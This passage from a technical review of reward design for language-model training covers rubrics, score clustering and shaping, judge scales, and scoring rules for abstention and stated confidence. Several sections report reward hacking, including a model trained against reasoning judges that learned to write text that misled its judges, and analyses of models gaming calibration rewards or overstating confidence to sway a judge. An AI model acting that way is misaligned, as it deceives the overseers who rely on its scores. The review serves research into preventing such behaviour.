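Since GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, these win rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured its preferences. The researchers chose this setup to separate rubric quality from disagreement between graders. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, improved less, from 0.300 to 0.351. In longer runs, overoptimization also began later with the most refined rubrics.

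The refinements helped most on pairs of high-quality responses, as the theorem suggests they should. The rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3 to 47.9 percent on those pairs, and from 66.2 to 69.8 percent on weaker pairs. The measure counts every tie as an error, so agreement below 50 percent does not mean that the rubrics usually reversed the order. Much of the improvement may have come from breaking ties.

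### Grouping scores that are too close to separate

Viswanathan and colleagues took the opposite approach and merged scores that a reward model cannot reliably distinguish. Their method runs the reward model several times on each response, with a random 2 percent of the model's internal signals switched off, and uses the spread of the scores to estimate uncertainty. It then groups responses whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other. Each group's reward is a whole number, one higher than that of the group below. The group boundaries move with the scores for each prompt, so they are less likely to split equally good responses.

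The researchers compared this clustering with simpler methods on a benchmark of questions that have several acceptable answers. Clipping replaced the most extreme 20 percent of scores with less extreme ones, and the binary version split the scores at their median. The table gives results for two of the four reward models.

| Treatment of scores | Skywork V1, discriminative ability (%) | Skywork V1, specificity (%) | GRM, discriminative ability (%) | GRM, specificity (%) |
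|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.2 | 42.4 | 97.0 | 41.4 |
| Clipped | 99.0 | 44.2 | 92.9 | 33.9 |
| Split at the median | 67.6 | 60.4 | 66.5 | 59.4 |
| Clustered | 97.4 | 52.5 | 82.6 | 78.5 |

The median split loses discriminative ability because its boundary is badly placed. It always passes about half of the responses, however many are good, so it gives many good responses the same score as bad ones. Clustering avoids most of that loss with Skywork V1 but still loses 14 points with GRM.

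To test the effect on training, the researchers built a reward model with a known flaw. Most of its training pairs favoured responses that followed instructions, but 20 percent favoured responses with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". A model trained on the unchanged scores filled its answer to a riddle with "possibly", and its accuracy at following instructions eventually fell. Clustering reduced the hedging and preserved accuracy. Clipping worked well when 10 percent of the pairs favoured hedging but failed badly at 20 percent.

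They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three benchmarks. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no significant difference. In one of those 14, with Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, average accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of the three runs broke down. The drop did not count as significant because the runs varied so widely. Some runs with unchanged scores broke down in the same way, so clustering probably did not cause the failure, but it did not prevent it either.

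### Limiting how much a high score can earn

A reward can also stay continuous but flatten at the top. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference response and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

$$r' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

The curve is steepest where a response scores the same as the reference. Near that point, scoring 0.03 higher than another response adds 0.0075 to the reward. When both responses score about 5 points above the reference, the same lead adds only 0.0002. Training therefore does little to push the model toward very high scores, which are the least trustworthy.

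Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second model, the critic, to predict rewards. The table shows how often, after adjusting for length, a judge preferred the trained model to the version before reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0 |
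| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8 |

These are scores at the end of training, after the first two runs had collapsed. The researchers acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that training can be stopped over a longer period and still produce a good model. A fixed ceiling on the reward did reduce hacking in another of their experiments, so the failure of clipping does not show that upper limits are useless. The clipping limits followed the average score, so they could rise as the model learned to exploit the reward model.

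The sigmoid made less difference under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that it works largely by stabilizing the critic, which GRPO does not have. It may also be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which undoes most of the sigmoid's shrinking when those scores lie in a narrow range.

### Tasks that benefit from finer scores

Fine scores are safest when they directly measure what the designer wants. Verma judges risk this way and counts box overlap among the safest scores. Box overlap, used to score models that locate objects in pictures, is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area they cover.

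*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares using the overlap itself as the reward with using binary rewards for exceeding 0.5 or 0.75. All three versions placed about 78 percent of boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5. Each binary version fell behind the continuous one at standards stricter than its own threshold, because a barely acceptable box had received the same reward as a nearly perfect one. Using more samples per picture did not close the gap. The binary versions also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the reward.

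Word overlap measures correctness less directly. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with search and calculation tools. One version received a reward of 1 only when its answer exactly matched the correct one, while the other received partial credit based on the share of words the two answers had in common. Average exact-match accuracy on five benchmarks was 48.0 with the binary reward and 48.2 with the graded one.

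The average combines gains on some datasets with losses on others. Graded credit raised accuracy from 40.4 to 41.6 on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue, two sets of factual questions that require several searches. It lowered accuracy on the arithmetic and financial questions in GSM8K and FinQA, where one wrong digit can make an answer useless. For example, if the correct answer were "12.5 million", an answer of "13.5 million" would earn 0.5 because half of its words match.

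*Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge's probabilities directly. The researchers used no human labels to train a small classifier that estimates whether a response meets a constraint, such as writing in a certain author's style. Its positive examples were responses to instructions that included the constraint, and its negative examples were responses to the same instructions without the constraint. For constraints that have explicit rules, such as a required format, they used programs instead. The table compares the classifier's probabilities with 0-or-1 verdicts for a 7-billion-parameter model.

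| Benchmark | Before training | 0-or-1 verdicts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 61.7 | 69.9 | 71.7 |
| FollowBench | 41.7 | 47.1 | 49.1 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 58.7 | 60.7 |
| Collie | 25.2 | 26.9 | 27.0 |

Using probabilities as rewards raised scores by about two points on three benchmarks and made almost no difference on the others. Either reward produced most of the improvement. Both versions gave partial credit by averaging the scores for all the constraints, so they differed only in how finely they scored each constraint. In *Echo-N1*, discrete rewards did better than continuous ones for empathetic dialogue. The results may differ because a classifier's uncertainty is more informative about a concrete constraint than about something as subjective as empathy.

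### The number of points on a judge's scale

Designers who ask a language model for a score also have to choose the score's range. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human and average model scores with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical.

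| Scale | Agreement | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall, but agreement did not fall steadily as the range grew. On the open-ended questions in MT-Bench, the 0-to-10 scale did best. All three scales allowed fractions, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment tested the range of numbers rather than the number of available levels.

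The models were also less consistent on open-ended work. When the same model scored the same items on all three scales, the correlation between its scores averaged about 0.95 for detecting toxic text but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. Even the smallest average gap between model and human scores, 0.111, is nearly four times the difference between scores of 0.71 and 0.74. Part of that gap may be a constant offset, which doesn't affect GRPO, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that such a small difference in a judge's scores reflects quality.

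### What reasoning judges change

A judge that reasons before it gives a score might make fewer errors that a model can exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to predict the scores of a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of these models gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. To get a finer reward, the researchers multiplied each possible score by the probability the judge gave it and added the results. For example, a judge that gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8 awards 7.4.

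All the language models trained with the non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking, whether the judge had 1.7 billion or 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, performance declined later and generally reached a higher peak. Giving the largest judge a rubric from GPT-OSS-120B for each prompt improved its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale, but did not prevent hacking.

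Models trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept earning higher reference scores from GPT-OSS-120B. The judges' accuracy on a fixed test does not explain this, since the smaller reasoning judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B less (85.9) than the largest non-reasoning judge did. The reasoning judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. Judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone did not prevent hacking, and judges that reasoned longer produced models with higher reference scores.

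However, the rising reference scores were misleading. The researchers read the output of one of the highest-scoring models and found it had learned to write text that misled judges instead of answering the request. GPT-OSS-120B still gave this text high scores after several changes to its instructions, and GPT-4.1 also rated it highly on a separate benchmark. The training judge and the reference judge shared a weakness, so comparing their scores could not reveal the hacking.

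## Scoring guesses, abstentions and stated confidence

A model that doesn't know the answer to a factual question can guess, abstain or state how confident it is. Credit for "I don't know" falls between the credit for a right answer and a wrong one, and its size determines when guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. Credit for stated confidence can also reward a model for reporting exactly how likely it is to be right, but only under certain conditions.

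### The price of a guess

Suppose a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and an abstention scores *c*. Answering scores *p* on average, so it is better than abstaining when *p* is greater than *c*.

A test can also give 0 for abstaining and subtract points for a wrong answer. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), the expected score for answering is

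$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, and a penalty of 9 makes it worthwhile above 90 percent.

Giving *t* points for abstaining is equivalent to penalizing wrong answers. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives exactly the scores from the penalty scheme. A designer who wants to avoid negative marks can therefore create the same incentive with partial credit for abstaining.

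The credit for a wrong answer matters as much as the credit for abstaining. If a rubric gives wrong answers *w* points for being clear and well organized, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{c-w}{1-w}.$$

If a rubric gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.3 for abstaining and 0.2 for a well-written wrong answer, a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 12.5 percent. If the wrong answer earns at least as much as abstaining, guessing never scores lower than abstaining.

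GRPO shifts these thresholds because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has one abstention and three attempts, each right with probability *p*. The abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 if all three attempts fail, however little credit it earned, and −1.73 if all three succeed, even if it earned almost full credit. When the designer sets the threshold at 0.9, GRPO on average pushes the model toward answering once *p* passes about 0.65. A threshold of 0.1 becomes about 0.35, and only a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, leaves all three thresholds unchanged.

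### Why binary grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating plausible falsehoods, because of how they are scored. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

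Kalai and colleagues base part of their explanation on pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

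Later training could teach the model to abstain when it is uncertain, but binary grading doesn't reward it for doing so. An abstention always scores 0. Some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, so its expected score is above 0. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however uncertain the model is.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right. Under binary grading, the guessing model scores 64 and the abstaining model scores 60. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the guessing model's score drops to 28 and the abstaining model's stays at 60.

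Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, an admission of ignorance appears to score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination, so partial credit does not encourage abstaining here.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing established benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence threshold, such as "answer only if you are more than 75 percent confident", and the matching penalty for a wrong answer. (The paper gives that penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the penalty is unstated, either a cautious model or a bold one can score higher, depending on the size of the penalty. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adapt to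 every threshold. They call this behavioral calibration, meaning that the model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and otherwise abstains.

The mathematical point is sound, but it concerns incentives rather than what happens in training. A survey of benchmarks doesn't show which rewards developers use, and a developer can penalize wrong answers in training while the benchmarks stay binary. The three categories are also crude. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a "false trichotomy", because errors differ in seriousness and people express doubt in many ways, such as hedging or leaving out a detail. For a long answer like a biography, they suggest that counting the errors would be natural, but graders would again have to choose how heavily to penalize each one.

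### A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark around this idea. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, which models answer without searching the web. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A language model then sorts the answers into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted, and the score is

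$$100 \cdot \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}.$$

The penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, so answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50 percent. Partly correct answers score 0, as abstentions do. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and 25 is partly correct. A model that can recall only the rounded figure gains nothing by giving it and risks a penalty if that figure is wrong, although 25 would be useful to many people.

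The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, with hallucination rates of 81 and 64 percent. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36 percent correctly but led with a score of 4.8, because it made fewer wrong guesses. Only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that even the most cautious model attempted 42 percent of the questions.

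In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy or were public, and adds new ones. The table gives results from its leaderboard, recorded before the release of Claude Fable 5.2. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the other two in the row.

| Model | Net score | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
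| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59* | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68 | 69* |

Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer correct answers but leads because it rarely gives wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted about 90 percent of the questions and got about three-quarters of those right, well above the 50 percent threshold, so its high hallucination rate does not prove that it guessed too often for this scoring rule. Whether its riskier guesses raised its score depends on how often its least certain answers were right, which can't be determined from the totals.

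The newest OpenAI models also guess often. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 percent and GPT-6.2 Sol 55 percent, although only Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra on accuracy. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. The two versions use different questions, so the rise from 51 to 59 percent may not reflect a change in behavior. The earlier fall shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing while most benchmarks still use binary grading, which weakens the case that changing those benchmarks is the only remedy.

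### Combining accuracy and hallucination rates

How a benchmark combines its measures can undo the incentive. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page explains that the company's main index does not use the net score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 percent. If *A* is a model's current accuracy and *H* its hallucination rate, both as fractions, answering one more question instead of abstaining raises the index only if

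$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-A) + (1-H)}.$$

The threshold therefore depends on the model's other answers. For Gemini 4 Carbon it is about 0.58, close to the net score's 0.5. For Claude Fable 5.1 it is above 1, so answering would not be worthwhile even if the model were certain it was right.

Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong and abstains on 10, so its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 22/32. If it replaces one abstention with a correct answer, the rate rises to 22/31, and the two components together fall from 8.36 to 8.35 points out of 15. The drop is tiny, and replacing a wrong answer with a right one still raises the index, but a score should not fall when a model answers an additional question correctly. The net score does not have this flaw.

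### Rewarding an honest probability

A user learns from an abstention only that the model's confidence is below some threshold. A model can also state a probability *q* that its answer is right. A scoring rule for *q* is proper if reporting its true belief maximizes the model's expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

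$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on *q*, and the squared term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.30 if it reports 1.

The absolute difference between report and outcome does not have this property. The best report is the median of the model's beliefs, as with the proof verifier's reward, and here that median is 1 when *p* is above one half and 0 when it is below.

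### From a few tiers to a full probability

Suppose that a test offers a bet at each of three thresholds, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A bet at threshold *t* earns 1 − *t* points if the answer is right and loses *t* points if it is wrong. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the bet's expected value is *p* − *t*, so it is worth accepting when *p* is above *t*. Adding up the accepted bets, from none to all three, gives four tiers of confidence.

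| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Best choice when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | below 0.25 |
| Low | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Medium | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| High | 1.50 | −1.50 | above 0.75 |

The choice shows only which quarter of the scale the belief lies in. A model with a 76 percent chance of being right does best with the same tier as one with a 99 percent chance. Adding tiers narrows the intervals, but a finite number of tiers can't eliminate them, because each tier's expected score is a straight line in *p* and the best tier changes only where two of the highest lines cross.

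To elicit an exact probability, a rule can offer a bet at every threshold. Let *w*(*t*) be the weight of the bet at threshold *t*. A model that reports *q* accepts all the bets below *q*, and its expected score is

$$\int_0^q (p-t)\,w(t)\,dt.$$

A bet adds to this total if its threshold is below *p* and subtracts from it if its threshold is above *p*. The total is therefore largest when *q* equals *p*, so the rule is proper for any non-negative weights.

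Conversely, any smooth proper rule can be expressed through a non-negative weight function of this kind. Damani and colleagues take this result, known as the Savage–Dawid representation, from Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 work on scoring rules. Equal weights give the Brier score. The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, has weights of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which grow without limit near 0 and 1. The same report is therefore best under every proper rule, but the rules differ in how much they penalize errors in each part of the scale.

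The coarse scheme is sometimes at least as good. If a user will act only on answers that are at least 90 percent likely to be right, a single bet at 0.9 rewards the distinction that matters to that user. A full probability is more useful when users have different thresholds or the designer doesn't know them.

### When the model also chooses the answer

A proper scoring rule is designed for a fixed question, but a language model usually chooses the answer whose correctness it is judging. If the reward came only from the Brier score, the model could give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that methods that train only for calibration can be exploited this way.

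Their own reward, introduced in the first section, adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. With an honest report, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

This rises with *p*, so the model always does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward is also exactly twice the total from equally weighted bets at every threshold between 0 and 1. Training with it therefore resembles training on Kalai and colleagues' penalties at every threshold at once, except that the model states one number instead of deciding separately at each threshold.

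With the log score in place of the Brier score, the expected reward for an honest report is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The table compares the two.

| Chance of being right | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Under the log version, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores higher than an honest attempt whose chance of being correct is below about 0.65. Such answers would be useless, even though the log score is strictly proper and the model's stated confidence would be perfectly accurate.

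Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. Let *λ* be the reward for a correct answer and *S*(*p*, 1) and *S*(*p*, 0) the penalties for stating confidence *p* when the answer is right and wrong. For an honest model, the rate at which the expected reward rises with *p* is

$$\lambda - S(p,1) + S(p,0).$$

(The last line of the published proof leaves out *λ* and reverses the signs, but the stated condition is correct.) Better answers never lower the expected reward if this rate is always zero or higher. For the Brier score with *λ* = 1, the rate is 2*p*, which just meets the condition, since it falls to zero at *p* = 0. If a correct answer earned only half a point, deliberately wrong answers would earn more on average than honest attempts with less than a 50 percent chance of success. For the log score, the penalty for a correct answer at very low confidence has no upper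 limit, so no finite *λ* is large enough. Restricting stated confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 would fix this, but only if a correct answer were worth at least 6.9 points.

Because of the 2*p* rate, a model that is almost always wrong gains little reward from improving when the Brier score is added. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.05 to the expected binary reward but only 0.0075 to the expected reward with the Brier score. The calibration reward therefore does not help a model find its first correct answers, which is the main purpose of partial credit on hard tasks.

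### Results with correctness plus Brier

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

The table compares the result to those from a binary reward and from a separate classifier that estimates how likely the binary-trained model's answers are to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, so lower is better. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

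| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets (%) | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on the original task by less than a point and made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated. The binary-trained model's calibration error equals its error rate on both sets of data, as happens when a model states full confidence in nearly every answer. The untrained model was already badly overconfident, so the binary reward did not create the problem. But it made calibration worse on the other datasets and did not reward correcting the overconfidence.

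The model trained with the calibration reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Leaving out this analysis at test time raised the model's calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained with the binary reward to write one lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the instruction to analyze uncertainty.

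On mathematics, the calibration reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy (72.7 compared with 72.9 percent). A version first trained to imitate 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis reached 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 47.8 percent before training to 43.8 percent.

When the model answered a question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence also produced better results than an ordinary majority vote. But the calibration error outside the training task was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another.

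Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. The model earns a point for every correct answer and loses the average Brier score across its answers. Averaging weakens the calibration penalty relative to the reward for being right. When the model gives three answers, the expected reward for an unlikely answer rises with its chance of being correct about two-thirds as fast as under a binary reward. With a single answer, it hardly rises at all.

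Puri and colleagues tested this method on medical diagnosis, where several conditions could fit the symptoms. They compared it with a model trained on single answers with confidence, which they sampled three times. The average number of correct diagnoses in a set of three rose from 0.65 to 0.77, but the chance that a single chosen diagnosis was correct fell from 55 to 43 percent. The method therefore suits a doctor who wants a list of possibilities better than one who wants a single answer.

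### Five proper rules for forecasting

The same report is best under every strictly proper rule, so a model with unlimited training should learn the same probabilities from any of them. In August 2026, Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast events in the news, such as whether a candidate would win an election. The model read articles published before a cutoff date, and the outcomes were taken from later articles.

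The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, and kept the starting model, data and training settings the same for all five rules. Three were the log, Brier and spherical scores. The other two, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from a family whose weights over the thresholds follow a beta distribution. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near one half. The log score is safe here because the model cannot choose which event to forecast, so it cannot earn credit for a deliberately wrong answer.

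Each trained model made five forecasts per test question. Ranking is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not.

| Training rule | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
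| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rules improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. For comparison, 28.5 percent of the test events happened, and a forecaster who always gave that probability would score 0.204.

The differences between the rules are harder to interpret, because the main comparison used only one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions three times each. The model trained on the Brier score had a very slightly better Brier score than the log model in the main comparison (0.1648 against 0.1653), but the log model did better on average in the repeats (0.1651 against 0.1662). The three Brier runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the best four rules in the table, so the order of those four could easily be due to chance.

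The log version's advantage in calibration held up somewhat better in the repeats, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066 for the Brier version, although one of the three log runs did worse than one of the Brier runs. A more detailed analysis, which split forecasting error into three sources, found that across the repeated runs the log version's forecasts were less biased and varied less at random, while the Brier version's contained more information about which events would happen.

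Beta(8,8) had the worst Brier score and calibration of the five, perhaps because it puts only 0.4 percent of its weight on thresholds below 0.2, compared with 20 percent for the Brier score and 56 percent for Beta(2,8). It therefore barely rewards a model for distinguishing an event with a 5 percent chance from one with a 15 percent chance, which may matter here because most events in the dataset did not happen. This explanation rests on a single run, which also produced much longer responses than the others.

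The study covers one model and one set of questions, and the researchers did not tune the training settings for each rule. It is stronger evidence for using a proper rule for forecasting than for using any particular one. The choice of rule may matter more when the weights leave out a region where many of the true probabilities lie.

### Outcomes that the model can influence

The proof that honest reports are best assumes that changing the report does not change the outcome. Turtel and colleagues meet this condition by having a separate system decide what happened from later news, without seeing the forecast or the model's reasoning. Damani and colleagues came close to meeting it in training by comparing each answer with a known one. They limited the mathematics problems to those with numerical answers so that software could check the answers reliably.

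A judge's opinion of quality does not meet the condition, because the response can change that opinion. Suppose an answer has a 50 percent chance of being right, and the judge passes every right answer and 40 percent of wrong ones. The answer then passes 70 percent of the time, so a proper scoring rule rewards the model for stating a confidence of 0.7. Checking calibration with the same judge would show no error. As with other judged rewards, the model can also gain by making its wording more persuasive.

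The problem gets worse if the judge sees the stated confidence, *q*. Suppose sounding sure makes the judge more lenient, so the chance of passing is 0.5 + 0.2*q*. The honest report is 0.625, which matches the pass rate it produces and earns 0.39 on average. But reporting 0.83 raises the pass rate to 0.67 and earns 0.42. The model gains by overstating its confidence, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper when the report doesn't affect the outcome.

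Hiding the confidence from the judge removes this second incentive. When Damani and colleagues used a language model to grade some of their test answers, they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the tested model's final answer, without the reasoning. This works for short factual answers, but an essay or medical advice has no separate final answer to check, so the judge has to read the text that the model can learn to make more persuasive.

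## How people respond to score tiers in benchmarks and examinations

Scoring rules influence people as well as models. They can affect which skills a developer improves before the next benchmark, which pupils a school gives extra lessons, and whether an examiner awards an answer one more point. Unlike a training algorithm, people can usually see what earns credit before they act.

### Two systems with the same number of points

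*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, where AI agents browse internal websites, write code and message simulated colleagues. Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. In one programming task, an agent earns points for copying a code repository, building the program and starting it as a server. An agent that only copies the repository earns some of the points but produces nothing the company could use.

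The benchmark reports two scores. Full completion, *F*, is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial completion score is

$$S = 0.5\,\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5\,F.$$

An unfinished task always scores below 0.5. In a task with four equal checkpoints, each of the first three the agent passes adds 0.125, and the last adds 0.625.

Suppose two systems attempt 100 tasks, each with two equal checkpoints. The Finisher completes 50 tasks and does nothing on the others. The Starter passes one checkpoint in every task and finishes none. The last column of the table covers a variant of the Starter that does half the steps in every checkpoint, assuming checkpoints allow half credit.

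| Scoring rule | Finisher | Starter | Starter, half of every checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full completion | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| TheAgentCompany's partial score | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of checkpoints met in full | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Share of points earned | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The Finisher scores 50 under every rule, while the Starter scores from 0 to 50 depending on the rule. If the Starter did 60 percent of each task, it would score 10 points more than the Finisher on the share of points earned, but 20 points less on TheAgentCompany's partial score.

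The right rule depends on what happens to unfinished work. If each task takes a person an hour, both systems leave 50 hours of work. If picking up someone else's half-finished task takes an extra ten minutes, the Starter leaves about 67 hours. It leaves even more if the first checkpoint is the easier one.

HealthBench assigns each criterion between −10 and 10 points and divides a response's total by the positive points available. A response that earns 5 of 10 points but has a fault worth −3 drops from 50 to 20 percent. A bad enough response can score below zero, so partial work can score lower than no work.

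The scoring rule also changes how far apart systems appear. With the model GPT-4o, the agent program OpenHands completed 8.6 percent of TheAgentCompany's tasks, and a rival program, OWL RolePlay, completed 4.0 percent, less than half as many. Their partial scores were 16.7 and 11.3 percent. Solving the partial-score formula for the average share of points earned gives about 25 and 19 percent, so OpenHands leads by only about a third on that measure.

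Many newer benchmarks report both partial scores and how often tasks are completed in full. *AgentTime* (2026) lists the scoring rules of several benchmarks it used to test agents. OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam and TUA-Bench give partial scores but count a task as a success only at full marks. PaperBench, which grades attempts to replicate research papers against a weighted rubric, has no pass mark. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, reports the average partial score alongside the share of perfect scores, and treats some rubric items as critical.

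Scores can also differ in how finely they divide a task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) reports a strict success rate and three partial scores for web agents. The strictest partial score gives credit only for complete checkpoints, as in the third row of the table. A looser one gives credit for each correct step, so checkpoints with more steps count more.

### Thin evidence that developers tune to partial credit

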